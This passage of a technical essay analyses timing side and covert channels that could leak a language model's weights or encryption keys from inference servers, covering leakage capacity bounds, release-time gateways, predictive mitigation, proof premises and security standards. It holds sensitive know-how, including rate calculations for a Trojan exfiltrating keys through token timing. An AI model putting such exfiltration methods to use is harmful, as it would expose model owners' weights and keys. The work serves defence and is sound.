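The last option is to make the weight server's traffic constant, so that contention remains but carries no information about the weights. Let traffic(*w*, *x*) list the time, size, direction and address of every request that the server sends to shared memory or links. The property is:

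> for all *w*, *w′* and *x*: if out(*w*, *x*) = out(*w′*, *x*), then traffic(*w*, *x*) = traffic(*w′*, *x*)

This resembles the definition of a constant-time program, but also includes the time of each request. A constant-time proof could cover the addresses, but the times would also depend on the GPU's hardware.

Song and colleagues tested a partial defence. Their victim used either a small or a large region of memory, and the attacker tried to tell which. Without the defence, an attacker adapted to the victim's behaviour reached a balanced accuracy of 0.96. This fell to 0.70 when the victim padded the smaller region with 64 MiB, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, with 256 MiB. They warn that keeping the region's size constant is not enough, because the transfer rate still affects the delay when the region is large. They have not measured the full overhead on a production system.

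CloakLM also sends dummy traffic over PCIe, mainly to slow down anyone copying the GPU's memory. Unless the total traffic stays the same whatever the server does, this protects less than constant traffic would, because an attacker can average out random noise over many measurements.

Padding by the inference software does not protect against a Trojan in that software, which could leave the padding out. To stop a Trojan, a component outside its control would have to send requests on a fixed schedule, adding dummy requests when the software has none and delaying any that exceed the schedule. The proof would then have to cover that component and show that its schedule depends only on public information.

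## Bounding a timing channel that cannot be closed

Closing every timing channel can make a weight server too slow or too expensive to run. An operator can instead limit how much information a channel carries. Whether a given limit is low enough depends mostly on the size of the secret.

### Mutual information and capacity

Ge and colleagues measured leaks by their mutual information, the average number of bits that a timing reveals about a secret. To calculate it, let H(*w*) be the observer's uncertainty about *w* in bits, and H(*w* | *t*) the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the time *t*. Then:

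> I(*w*; *t*) = H(*w*) − H(*w* | *t*)

The toy server's reply time reveals only whether its weight is zero. If the weight is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, the uncertainty about it is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and observing the reply time removes 0.47 bits on average.

The *capacity* of a channel is the most mutual information a sender can achieve through its choice of signals. A Trojan in the toy server sends 1 bit per reply if it takes 1 cycle or 4 cycles equally often.

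Capacity can also be a rate. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the United States government's National Computer Security Center, recommends counting the number of different signal sequences, *N*(*t*), that take time *t*. The capacity is the limit of log₂ *N*(*t*) / *t* as *t* grows. If the Trojan's replies follow one another without a gap, each sequence begins with either a 1-cycle or a 4-cycle signal, so:

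> *N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − 1) + *N*(*t* − 4)

This number grows by a factor of about 1.38 per cycle, which gives a capacity of log₂ 1.38 ≈ 0.465 bits per cycle. Using the two signals equally often would give only 0.4 bits per cycle, because the average signal would take 2.5 cycles. The Trojan does better by using the short signal about 72 percent of the time.

### Measured rates and proved limits

When an experiment sends data through a channel, the rate it achieves is a lower bound on what an attacker can do. A better attacker might do more. For example, about 9 percent of the bits arrived wrong when Song and colleagues ran their host-memory channel at 100 bits per second. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability *e*, its capacity per bit sent is:

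> 1 − H(*e*), where H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

For an error rate of 9 percent, this is about 0.56. If the errors are independent and affect 0s and 1s equally, the channel could carry roughly 56 reliable bits per second with good error correction, nearly three times the 20 that the team achieved almost without error.

Collecting more data doesn't turn a measurement into an upper bound. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of observations of two timing channels on seL4 to compare defences. One defence delivered a server's responses at predictable times. The observations cannot rule out a cleverer way of using the same channels.

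An upper bound needs an argument that covers every possible sender. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2012), in *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels*, designed a programming language in which any program that type-checks provably leaks only a bounded amount through its external timing. The bound holds only on hardware that meets their formally stated assumptions.

Gligor's capacity calculation falls somewhere in between. It assumes no noise and no interference from other programs, because nobody can count on the noise being there. Other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75 percent. But the calculation uses measured operation times and covers only the channel that the analyst has modelled. In one such channel, on a secure version of Unix, the sender either filled a system table or left room in it, and the receiver tried to open a file to find out which. The calculated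 capacity of this channel was 47.6 bits per second.

### A fixed set of release times

The simplest upper bound comes from restricting when a response may leave. Suppose a release gate outside the Trojan's control holds each response until one of *k* scheduled times, for example 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 seconds after the prompt arrives. An observer can see at most *k* different outcomes, and an observation with *k* possible outcomes cannot carry more than log₂ *k* bits. Over *n* responses there are at most *kⁿ* patterns, so:

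> information in the timing of *n* responses ≤ *n* log₂ *k* bits

With eight release times, the limit is 3 bits per response. This limit is useful because it holds however the Trojan encodes its message and whatever the processor does. The release times don't have to be evenly spaced. Times of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 seconds give the same 3-bit limit and cover a much wider range of workloads.

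The bound requires that the schedule depend only on public information and that the gate follow it exactly. If a response leaves a few microseconds late whenever the server is busy, an observer with a good clock can see more than *k* outcomes. A response that never leaves is another outcome, which raises the limit for eight release times to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

With a single release time, the timing carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This holds only if the server never misses the deadline in a way that depends on a secret. Otherwise, a Trojan could send one bit per response by finishing either on time or late. Replacing a late answer with an error message doesn't help, because the client can see the error.

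Late responses can leak data even when they are rare. Suppose the gate sends every late response at one fixed later time and shuts the server down once more than 1 in 1,000 responses have been late. A Trojan can still choose which responses are late, so each response carries up to H(0.001) ≈ 0.0114 bits. A million responses carry up to about 11,400 bits, enough for 44 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

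A deadline that is never missed has to allow for the slowest computation. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) points out that a program with a constant running time must either cut its input short or reveal an upper limit on the input's size, and that fast computations have to wait as long as slow ones. A weight server could avoid some of this delay by sending the first token at a fixed time and later ones at fixed intervals. The total time would then reveal the length of the answer, which the client can see anyway.

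The same paper is about differential privacy, a weaker goal that only requires similar inputs, such as databases that differ in one person's record, to be hard to tell apart. Random delays can achieve this with less overhead, but they would be a poor defence against a Trojan, which can vary the running time by far more than one record would and repeat each signal until the noise averages out.

### Predictive mitigation

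Operators often don't know the slowest possible time in advance, or can't afford to make every client wait for it. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed a mechanism that learns a schedule as it goes. A component called a mitigator stands between the server and the client. In a simple version, it works like this:

1. The mitigator predicts, from public information alone, that each response will be ready 2 seconds after its prompt.
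2. If a response is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time.
3. If a response isn't ready by then, the mitigator doubles the prediction to 4 seconds for that response and all later ones. This begins a new *epoch*.

Within an epoch every response leaves exactly on schedule, so the timing reveals only where each new epoch began. Suppose the server sends *n* responses and the schedule changes at most *m* times. Each change happens at one of the *n* responses or not at all, so there are at most (*n* + 1)*ᵐ* patterns, and:

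> information in the timing ≤ *m* log₂(*n* + 1) bits

For a million responses and ten changes, this is about 200 bits. Eight release times would allow 3 million.

An honest server that is occasionally slow makes every later client wait longer, and after ten doublings each response takes 2,048 seconds, or 34 minutes. A Trojan could force those doublings, which would use up its 200 bits and leave the server practically useless. If the operator then resets the schedule to restore service, the Trojan gets a new allowance, so the bound has to include the number of resets.

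Askarov and colleagues show that mitigators of this general kind can meet any chosen limit on leakage if the operator accepts the loss of performance. In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers report one practical compromise, which limits leakage to 850 bits over 100,000 requests and increases latency by about 30 percent. That limit averages less than a hundredth of a bit per request, but the total is more than the combined length of three 256-bit keys.

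### From leakage rates to weights and keys

At 20 bits per second, a timing channel would take about 12,700 years to send a terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits), but 12.8 seconds to send a 256-bit encryption key.

If the server sends a million responses a day and the gate allows eight release times for each, the limit is 3 megabits a day, and the weights would take at least 7,300 years to leak. But language models usually stream their answers token by token. If a response has 500 tokens and the gate lets each leave at one of eight times, the limit rises to 1,500 bits per response, or 1.5 gigabits a day. The weights could then leak in about 15 years.

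The table compares these limits with the rates measured for some of the covert channels described earlier, ignoring transmission errors.

| Channel | Rate | 1 terabyte of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared host memory (measured) | 20 bits per second | 12,700 years | 12.8 seconds |
| Eight release times per response (limit) | 3 megabits per day | 7,300 years | 7 seconds |
| Eight release times per token (limit) | 1.5 gigabits per day | 15 years | 15 milliseconds |
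| NVLink between V100 GPUs (measured) | 71,000 bits per second | 3.6 years | 4 milliseconds |
| Shared cores of one H100 (measured) | 44 million bits per second | 2 days | 6 microseconds |

The release-time figures are upper bounds for a Trojan whose accomplice sees all the traffic. An accomplice who is an ordinary customer receiving 1,000 of the million daily responses would get at most 1.5 megabits a day under the per-token rule, and would need about 14,600 years to get the weights. Without a Trojan, the leak would normally be much slower, because a side channel generally carries orders of magnitude less data than a covert channel that uses the same mechanism, according to Ge and colleagues.

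These measures do little to protect keys. Under the per-token rule, a Trojan could send a 256-bit key in the timing of 86 tokens, a fraction of one answer.

This matters because developers may keep encrypted copies of the weights in backups or send them between data centres. Someone who steals a terabyte of encrypted weights needs only the key to recover the whole model. A channel slow enough to tolerate for the weights can therefore still expose them if the Trojan can also read the key. Replacing the key afterwards protects new copies but not the one already stolen. A safer design keeps the key in a separate component that decrypts the weights for the inference software without revealing the key to it, though that component also needs protection against timing leaks.

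### Parallel channels, compression and partial theft

A large service runs many copies of a model, and a Trojan in each could send a different part of the weights. A hundred machines with separate 20-bit-per-second channels could send all the weights in 127 years, and 10,000 machines could do it in about 15 months. Gligor suggests adding the rates of parallel channels, although the official criteria at the time did not require it. An operator should therefore set a limit for the whole service. The release-time limits above already cover the whole service because they count every response it sends, but they rise with traffic, so ten times as many responses would cut the 15 years to a year and a half.

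The stored size of the weights can also overstate how much data must be sent, because a Trojan that can read the weights can compress them first. Rounding each 16-bit weight to 4 bits, for instance, would cut the terabyte to 250 gigabytes and the 15 years to less than four, though it would make the stolen model somewhat worse. The relevant size is that of the smallest copy an attacker would find useful.

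For an adapted public model, that copy is just the developer's changes. If they fit in 100 megabytes, sending them would take about 15 months at 20 bits per second, nine months at 3 megabits a day, and 13 hours at 1.5 gigabits a day.

For a model trained from scratch, a fraction of the weights is probably worth much less than a proportional share of the model's value, because a dense network doesn't run properly with most of its layers missing. But it would be hard to say how large a fraction could leak safely, because stolen layers might help someone who is also training an imitation on the model's answers, and the arithmetic doesn't show how much.

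### The Orange Book thresholds

The United States Department of Defense faced a similar problem with computers that held classified files. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, often called the Orange Book, appeared in 1983 and became a departmental standard in 1985. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three figures:

- A channel above 100 bits per second is "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.
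- A channel below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most environments.
- Where possible, the system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

The guideline presents these as a compromise, since slowing a channel down often slows legitimate users too. Gligor criticizes the lower two figures, writing that no specific policy justifies them. He argues that an acceptable rate depends on the secret. In a system with up to 10,000 satellite images per application, a channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable, because an hour of use would release less than 0.2 percent of the data. In a system that generates 64-bit keys for 8-hour sessions, even 0.1 bits per second is too much, because a key would leak in under 11 minutes. He suggests 0.002 bits per second instead.

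A weight server contains both kinds of secret, bulk weights and keys. The old thresholds are stricter than necessary for the weights, at least on a single machine, because leaking a terabyte at 100 bits per second would take about 2,500 years. They are far too lax for a key. The guideline does not recommend auditing channels below 0.1 bits per second, but a channel at that rate would release a 256-bit key in 43 minutes.

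Auditing is a weak fallback. Gligor notes that it is impractical for some timing channels, including ones that use shared hardware, and that a sender can encrypt the data so nobody can tell afterwards what leaked.

A safe lower limit is hard to set for a key that stays in use for a long time, either. Keeping the total leakage of a 256-bit key below 256 bits over a year would require a limit of about 0.7 bits a day. Even that is too high, because once 200 bits have leaked, a well-equipped attacker could try all 2⁵⁶ remaining possibilities.

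## Which timing claims a weight-confidentiality specification can contain

The strictest timing clause that a useful weight server could meet says that, for the same prompts and released text, changing the weights never changes when anything appears on the server's external wires:

> for all *w*, *w′* and *x*: if out(*w*, *x*) = out(*w′*, *x*), then wires(*w*, *x*) = wires(*w′*, *x*)

Each part needs a careful definition:

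- *w* and *w′* are two sets of weights with the same public size and number format. Without this restriction, a small model would have to take as long as a large one. Both should also include any key that decrypts a stored copy of the weights, since even a slow channel can carry a key.
- *x* is everything that enters the server: the prompts from all clients, the clock cycle in which each arrives, and the random draws. Both runs start from the same hardware state, for example just after a reset.
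- out(*w*, *x*) is the complete text that the intended inference procedure computes for those prompts, without any times.
- wires(*w*, *x*) lists the signal on every external wire in every cycle. The cycles come from a clock whose speed doesn't depend on what the server is doing.

Defining out as the text released so far would permit an obvious leak. Suppose two sets of weights produce the same endless stream of words, but one releases a word every 20 milliseconds and the other every 50. From the first word on, the faster server is ahead, so the text released so far never matches. The clause's condition would then never apply, and the clause would not rule out the difference in timing.

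The clause can also take the form that Lau and colleagues use for processors. There must be a single function *f* such that, for every *w* and *x*:

> wires(*w*, *x*) = *f*(*x*, out(*w*, *x*))

This version is often easier to prove because an engineer can write *f* down. For example, if a server sends one word every 25 milliseconds, starting 2 seconds after the prompt, then *f* is that schedule with the words filled in.

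### A clause that permits a stated number of bits

A weaker clause lets the weights influence the wires but allows at most 2ᴮ different patterns, where *B* is the permitted number of bits. If the clause counts the patterns for fixed inputs, which is the obvious way to write it, a client can learn more than *B* bits by choosing each prompt after timing the previous reply.

Suppose a server holds two secret bits, *a* and *b*, and always answers "ok". Its first reply is fast or slow depending on *a*. Its second reply is fast or slow depending on *b* if the second prompt contains the correct value of *a*, and always fast otherwise. If the client fixes both prompts in advance, only three timing patterns are possible. There are four if the client instead infers *a* from the timing of the first reply and puts it in the second prompt, so the client learns both bits.

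The clause therefore has to count patterns for each client strategy *s*, a rule for choosing the next prompt from everything seen so far:

> for every *s*, and every set *V* of weights that give the same answers to every prompt *s* might send: the weights in *V* produce at most 2ᴮ different patterns on the wires

When *B* = 0, this is the strict clause. That clause doesn't need to mention strategies, because a client that has seen no difference between two runs sends the same next prompt in both.

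As with any leakage limit, *B* should apply to the whole service, for as long as the secret is worth stealing.

### Five premises of a proof

For a server without a gateway, a proof of the strict clause would need five premises:

1. The observer sees only the signals at a named physical interface.
2. The hardware's timing depends only on listed events, such as branch outcomes and memory addresses.
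3. The software keeps the weights out of those events, except where the released text reveals them anyway.
4. No other program shares the hardware, or strict partitions separate those that do.
5. The device in use matches the verified design.

If two sets of weights cause the same events, and nothing else affects timing, the wires carry the same signals in the same cycles. This argument is valid, but each premise still needs checking.

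The interface is the easiest part of the specification to state precisely. In Lau and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can drive every digital input and watch every digital output in each cycle, so nobody has to audit what happens inside the chip. This model is also cautious for remote clients, who see the same signals through a noisy network. But an attacker may use something other than the digital inputs and outputs. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attack that recovered a single-precision weight from power measurements after profiling how power draw varied with the data.

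A server may also have wires that the specification doesn't list. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the small management computer on most server boards, which has its own network connection and can report temperatures and GPU performance counters. Nvidia restricts what this computer can read in confidential mode, but the definition of wires should still include its port.

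For hardware timing, the best evidence comes from proofs for small open RISC-V processors. Reineke points out that commercial chip manufacturers publish too little about their microarchitectures to guarantee security, and that a future chip could add new leaks while still conforming to its instruction set. The list of events could also omit a whole kind of event. The delays that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured on Intel's matrix unit depend on how long the unit has been idle, which isn't a property of any one instruction.

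Outsiders know even less about GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) bases its account on fragmentary information. The researchers could instrument only the kernel module, the system's one open-source component, and had to speculate about parts their experiments couldn't reach.

The software premise looks more achievable. Dense matrix multiplication has public branches and addresses, and the activation functions that Tyvodar and colleagues wrote took the same number of cycles for every input they tested. A proof would also have to cover the compiled code, since a compiler can remove constant-time protections written into the source. Arm's *Security Recommendations* (April 2026) warned that some optimisations in modern versions of Clang may defeat constant-time code. On some platforms, these optimisations introduced timing leaks into code that checks padding. Analysing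 the compiled program, as Lau and colleagues did for Salsa20, avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with sparse kernels or expert routing, where memory addresses depend on the weights by design.

Giving the weight server its own machine is the most convincing protection against other users. Where domains must share hardware, a partitioning proof is possible in principle. Lau and colleagues cite MTIsolation, which proved timing isolation for enclaves on a circuit design. Existing GPU partitions don't meet this standard. *Veiled Pathways* found covert and side channels between instances under MIG, which it describes as Nvidia's strictest isolation mode, and used frequency scaling to build one of them. The seL4 work doesn't supply the missing proof either, because Buckley and colleagues leave shared interconnects and memory controllers out of scope.

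A proof about a design can't establish that a particular chip follows it. Nvidia GPUs contain a key that lets a customer check the device's identity, and they run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. These checks make it harder to substitute a different device, but they don't compare the circuit with a verified design. Wang and Oswald note that the security of such hardware depends on trust in the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously.

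An operator could do more with an open design. Lau and colleagues say automated tools could check, cycle by cycle, whether another description of the circuit is equivalent to theirs. This would connect the proof to the files sent to the factory, though someone would still have to inspect samples of the chips that come back.

### A shared GPU cloud server

The premises fail most clearly on a shared cloud server. A co-tenant observes the server from inside the machine, for example through the memory controller, so a clause about the network cable alone would not cover those observations. A broader clause would need a model of every shared component, which the customer doesn't have.

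Confidential computing helps with threats other than timing channels. A white paper from Anthropic describes principles for using it to protect a model's weights, users' data or both. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, whole GPUs are assigned to one virtual machine and the performance counters are off. Blackwell systems encrypt traffic between GPUs, unlike the older Hopper systems, but neither hides the timing of that traffic. Jain and colleagues report that confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to latency and that most inference runs without it.

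The customer could run a program that holds each reply until a fixed time. But the cloud provider's software controls when that program runs, so the customer can't guarantee that replies will leave on schedule. An accurate specification for this design would make no timing claim and list the protections as assumptions.

### A dedicated server behind a gateway

Suppose the GPU server runs alone on a machine and connects to the outside only through a small gateway. The gateway receives prompts, passes them to the GPU server, stores the tokens that come back, and releases them at fixed times.

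Let *g* be everything the GPU server sends to the gateway, including when it arrives, and let gate(*x*, *g*) be the signals on the gateway's external wires. The gateway needs this property:

> for all *x*, *g* and *g′*: if *g* and *g′* deliver the same tokens, each before its deadline, then gate(*x*, *g*) = gate(*x*, *g′*)

Here *g* can be any behaviour, including that of a GPU that skips zeros or a Trojan that varies its speed on purpose. The proof uses no facts about how the GPU works. So the gateway can hide GPU timing from anyone who sees only the gateway's external wires, as long as every token arrives on time and information has no other way out.

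A gateway with a fixed timetable can still break this property in less obvious ways:

- If it stops accepting prompts when the GPU's queue is full, clients can detect the backlog. It has to accept or refuse prompts according to a public rule.
- If the GPU server interrupts the gateway's processor whenever a token is ready, the interruptions can delay the release of other tokens. The gateway should instead check for tokens at fixed times.
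- If the two sides share memory, the GPU server's writes can delay the gateway's reads. The link needs its own buffer that can serve both sides without delay.
- If the GPU server heats the gateway or disturbs its power supply, the gateway's clock may speed up or slow down slightly. Buckley and colleagues list temperature among the physical channels that their own work excludes.

The gateway hides when the GPU produces a token, but it can't check whether the token is the one the model should have produced. The functional part of the specification still has to rule out a Trojan that encodes weights in the choice of output tokens, which requires a proof or some other check of the GPU's results.

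A gateway is much closer in size to systems that researchers have already verified. Besides Notary and Parfait, Lau and colleagues cite Knox, a method for verifying hardware security modules, small devices that guard keys. They would need to extend their own method before applying it to a gateway, because a gateway runs indefinitely and connects a network to a GPU server that runs on a separate clock.

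Building the gateway on seL4 would introduce a different gap. Sison reports that nobody has proved that seL4's system calls behave in all the ways that verified programs need to assume, for example when a program waits for a message. Proofs for some motivating cases are almost complete. A gateway made entirely of fixed circuitry would avoid operating-system questions.

### When a computation overruns its slot

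The gateway's weak point is the assumption that every token arrives on time. A reserve of finished tokens makes this much easier to satisfy. Suppose the gateway releases the first token 2 seconds after the prompt and another every 25 milliseconds. The deadline for token *k*, in seconds, is then:

> 2 + 0.025 × (*k* − 1)

A GPU that needs 20 milliseconds per token finishes a 500-token answer in 10 seconds, while the gateway takes about 14.5 seconds to release it. The GPU could therefore pause for a second at any point without missing a deadline. The gateway's slower release means the client waits longer for the full answer.

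Some tokens will still be late, for instance when a GPU fails. Sending a late token as soon as it arrives would reveal the delay. Filling its slot with an empty encrypted packet of the usual size would hide the gap from someone tapping the network, but not from the client. A Trojan working with that client could therefore still send up to one bit per slot.

The safest response is to stop the whole service at the first missed slot and have someone investigate. One stop among *N* slots reveals at most log₂(*N* + 1) bits, as with a schedule change in predictive mitigation.

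A service that sends a million 500-token responses a day has about 1.8 × 10¹¹ slots a year, so the timing of a stop reveals at most about 37 bits. If the service restarts after each stop, three stops in a year could reveal up to about 112 bits, assuming the restart time doesn't depend on a secret.

Few operators could accept a rule that takes the service down every time a GPU fails. Duplicate GPU servers would help, because the gateway could use whichever copy of a token arrived first. The operator could also tolerate a fixed number of misses, *m*, before stopping the service, which satisfies the weaker clause with *B* at about 37*m*. With a thousand misses a year, *B* would be about 37,000 bits, more than enough to leak any keys on the GPU server, so the operator has to keep them elsewhere.

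### An open accelerator with a static schedule

In a statically scheduled accelerator, the compiler decides in advance which cycle each operation will start in. The accelerator has no caches or queues whose contents could change the schedule. Suppose such a chip has 65,536 multipliers, and every multiplication takes 4 cycles. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, so one pass through it takes 256 rounds, or 1,024 cycles, whatever the weights are.

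To prove the strict clause for this chip, its designers would show that no signal controlling when something happens depends on a weight. Automatic tools might be able to do most of this proof. Lau and colleagues describe hardware languages such as SecVerilog, which label each signal as secret or public and check where secrets can flow. These languages may reject safe designs because their checks can't account for the logic that prevents a leak, but a chip with a fixed timetable should need little logic of that kind.

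A fixed timetable is hardest to achieve outside the multipliers. A large model needs memory beyond the chip and links to other chips, often with separate clocks. Expert routing doesn't fit a fixed timetable unless the chip runs every expert. The chip also can't save time by skipping multiplications by zero, and its power draw still depends on the weights. No accelerator suitable for large language models appears to have a published proof that its timing is independent of the weights.

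The table sorts the claims for the three designs.

| | Shared GPU cloud server | Dedicated server and gateway | Open accelerator with a static schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Nothing about timing | The gateway's release times, once someone completes the proof | The timing of the circuit, if the methods scale |
| Assumed | The provider's isolation works as described | The gateway is the only way out, and its clock is independent of the GPU | The factory built the published design, and outside memory keeps to the timetable |
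| Measured | Response times, and delays that a test program can detect on the same machine | Token arrival times and missed slots | Clock speed under load, and samples of finished chips |
| Left open | Leaks through shared memory, links and power limits | Power, emissions and a Trojan's choice of words | Power, emissions and links between chips |

The gateway design is currently the most realistic of the three because it replaces a claim about every GPU operation with a claim about deadlines, and an operator can check whether each deadline is met.

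### One theorem or separate hardware arguments

A specification could include timing in its main theorem. Alternatively, the theorem could cover only whether the server computes and releases the right values, with separate arguments about the hardware.

A single theorem lets a proof checker confirm that the software and hardware parts fit together. With separate arguments, the software team may assume that multiplication takes constant time while the hardware team guarantees something weaker. Combining the proofs can also leave less for people to trust. For example, Lau and colleagues' processor specification of about 700 lines needs an audit only if the hardware proof stands alone.

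People who prefer a small functional proof can point to seL4, where an attempt to record the addresses the kernel touches broke hundreds of existing proofs. They can also argue that a theorem about one chip's timing, unlike a functional proof, doesn't survive a change of GPU. If the timing theorem assumes something nobody can check about a closed GPU, including the theorem may make the result look stronger than it is.

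Each argument seems right about a different component. The gateway's timing belongs in the theorem because the gateway is small, its verifiers have access to its design, and its timing is the reason for having it. The GPU is large and closed, and its manufacturer won't promise that its timing is independent of the data. The case for including the timing of data-centre accelerators would be much stronger if they became open to inspection.

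The two parts still need a formal connection, so even a small proof needs a model of time at the gateway. The theorem can then take this form:

> if every token meets its deadline and the gateway is the only way out, then the strict clause holds

The hardware arguments have to support the conditions after "if".

### Named assumptions and omissions

A specification that never mentions time doesn't tell its readers whether anyone considered timing leaks. A named assumption states what has to be true, who is responsible for it, how to test it and what happens if it is false. For the gateway design, the list might include these entries:

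| Assumption | Owner | Test | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token reaches the gateway before its deadline | Inference team | The gateway records arrivals and counts misses | Up to about 37 bits leak per miss |
| The gateway is the only way out | Data-centre team | Inspect the cables and try every management port | The leak has no known limit |
| GPU load doesn't affect the gateway's clock | Gateway team | Compare the clock with an external one while the GPU is idle and busy | Release times carry information |
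| Nobody outside the room can measure the GPU's emissions | Facilities team | Survey the surroundings with an antenna | Weights may leak without crossing the wires |

These tests differ in strength. The gateway can observe every missed deadline, so its record is enough to determine whether the assumption held. An antenna survey can find a signal but can't show that better equipment would find none. Including the entry still gives the facilities team something to check after a new power supply arrives.

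Naming an assumption does little more than record the risk if the assumption's owner has no access to the hardware, or if nothing happens when the test fails. Assuming that "timing does not depend on operands" would be worse for a closed GPU, because measurements have already contradicted it on some chips.

### What manufacturers promise and guidance requests

Manufacturers of ordinary processors already publish limited promises about timing, as Arm and Intel do for their data-independent timing modes. Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022) also covers timing that can vary with the settings of a floating-point control register, and identifies the processors that may be affected. An AMD document on CPU side channels (2026) names execution timing and power consumption as the two most popular and powerful.

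No accelerator manufacturer appears to publish an equivalent. Nvidia's white paper has a section on side-channel attacks, but it covers access through the management computer, and the next section covers performance counters. Neither contains a guarantee about how long a computation takes. Nvidia puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope and states in the legal notice that the paper "shall not be regarded as a warranty of a certain functionality". Such notices are common, but an operator couldn't use this document as a leakage contract.

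Guidance on protecting weights treats side channels as a serious threat, but it doesn't appear to require a timing contract either. Much of it builds on the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists side-channel attacks, including those that exploit leaked emanations, among the ways to steal weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) develops the highest level, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

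*Security Architecture*, part of that standard, finds that current commercial accelerators fall short. It notes that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell depends on protections in the main processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. It also warns about attacks that combine several authorised operations to extract data.

FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified environments. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls for funding research to harden AI chips against side-channel attacks, which it considers neglected but critical. The European standards body ETSI includes accelerator resource isolation among its security services for AI platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.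 Such isolation could cover memory access but not timing, so a buyer would have to ask whether timing is included.

The standards are still being developed. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), analyses threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. A NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) had sessions on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for level 3, and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

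Standards writers could start by asking manufacturers for much less than a full leakage contract: a mode in which, at a fixed clock speed, the duration of each matrix instruction doesn't depend on the values it processes. Intel's guidance for processors is a precedent, though accelerator makers would probably have to give up zero skipping in that mode. An operator with a gateway would need only a reliable upper limit on how long each token takes to make its timing argument.
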